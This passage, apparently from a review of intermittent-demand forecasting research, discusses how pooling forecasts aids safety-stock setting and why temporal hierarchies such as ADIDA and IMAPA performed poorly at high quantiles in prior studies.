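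Averaging also made past errors a better guide to future ones. For the combinations as a group, the error variance in the test weeks was closer to that in the fitting weeks than it was for single methods. This helps stock control even when average accuracy barely improves, because the planner can use only past errors to set the safety stock.

### Temporal hierarchies in the pool

None of these studies pools quantiles from a temporal hierarchy, with either equal or estimated weights. Wang and colleagues discuss hierarchies, but none of their nine methods uses one. Barrow and Kourentzes include MAPA, but they combine point forecasts for products that sell nearly every week.

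Li and colleagues come closest, since their quantile pool includes ADIDA and IMAPA, which both use longer periods. But both methods give flat forecasts and did poorly at high quantiles. ADIDA's loss at τ = 0.995 was almost four times that of Croston's method on the Walmart items and 1.8 times on the RAF parts. The paper does not explain why, but the errors may have come from spreading block totals evenly over the shorter periods, which would understate how much a single day or month can vary.

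A better test would add a reconciled hierarchy with ETS at the longer levels to the pool, and take the hierarchy's quantiles from past errors in the lead-time total. This would probably have little effect on an equally weighted pool, because the hierarchy's pinball loss at τ = 0.95 on the RAF parts was at most 2% lower than monthly TSB's. Replacing one of nine methods with one that is 2% better might improve the pool by a few tenths of a percent, which would be hard to detect in a single test window. Estimated weights could give the hierarchy more influence for parts with a real trend, but only if the forecaster estimated them from many parts at once.
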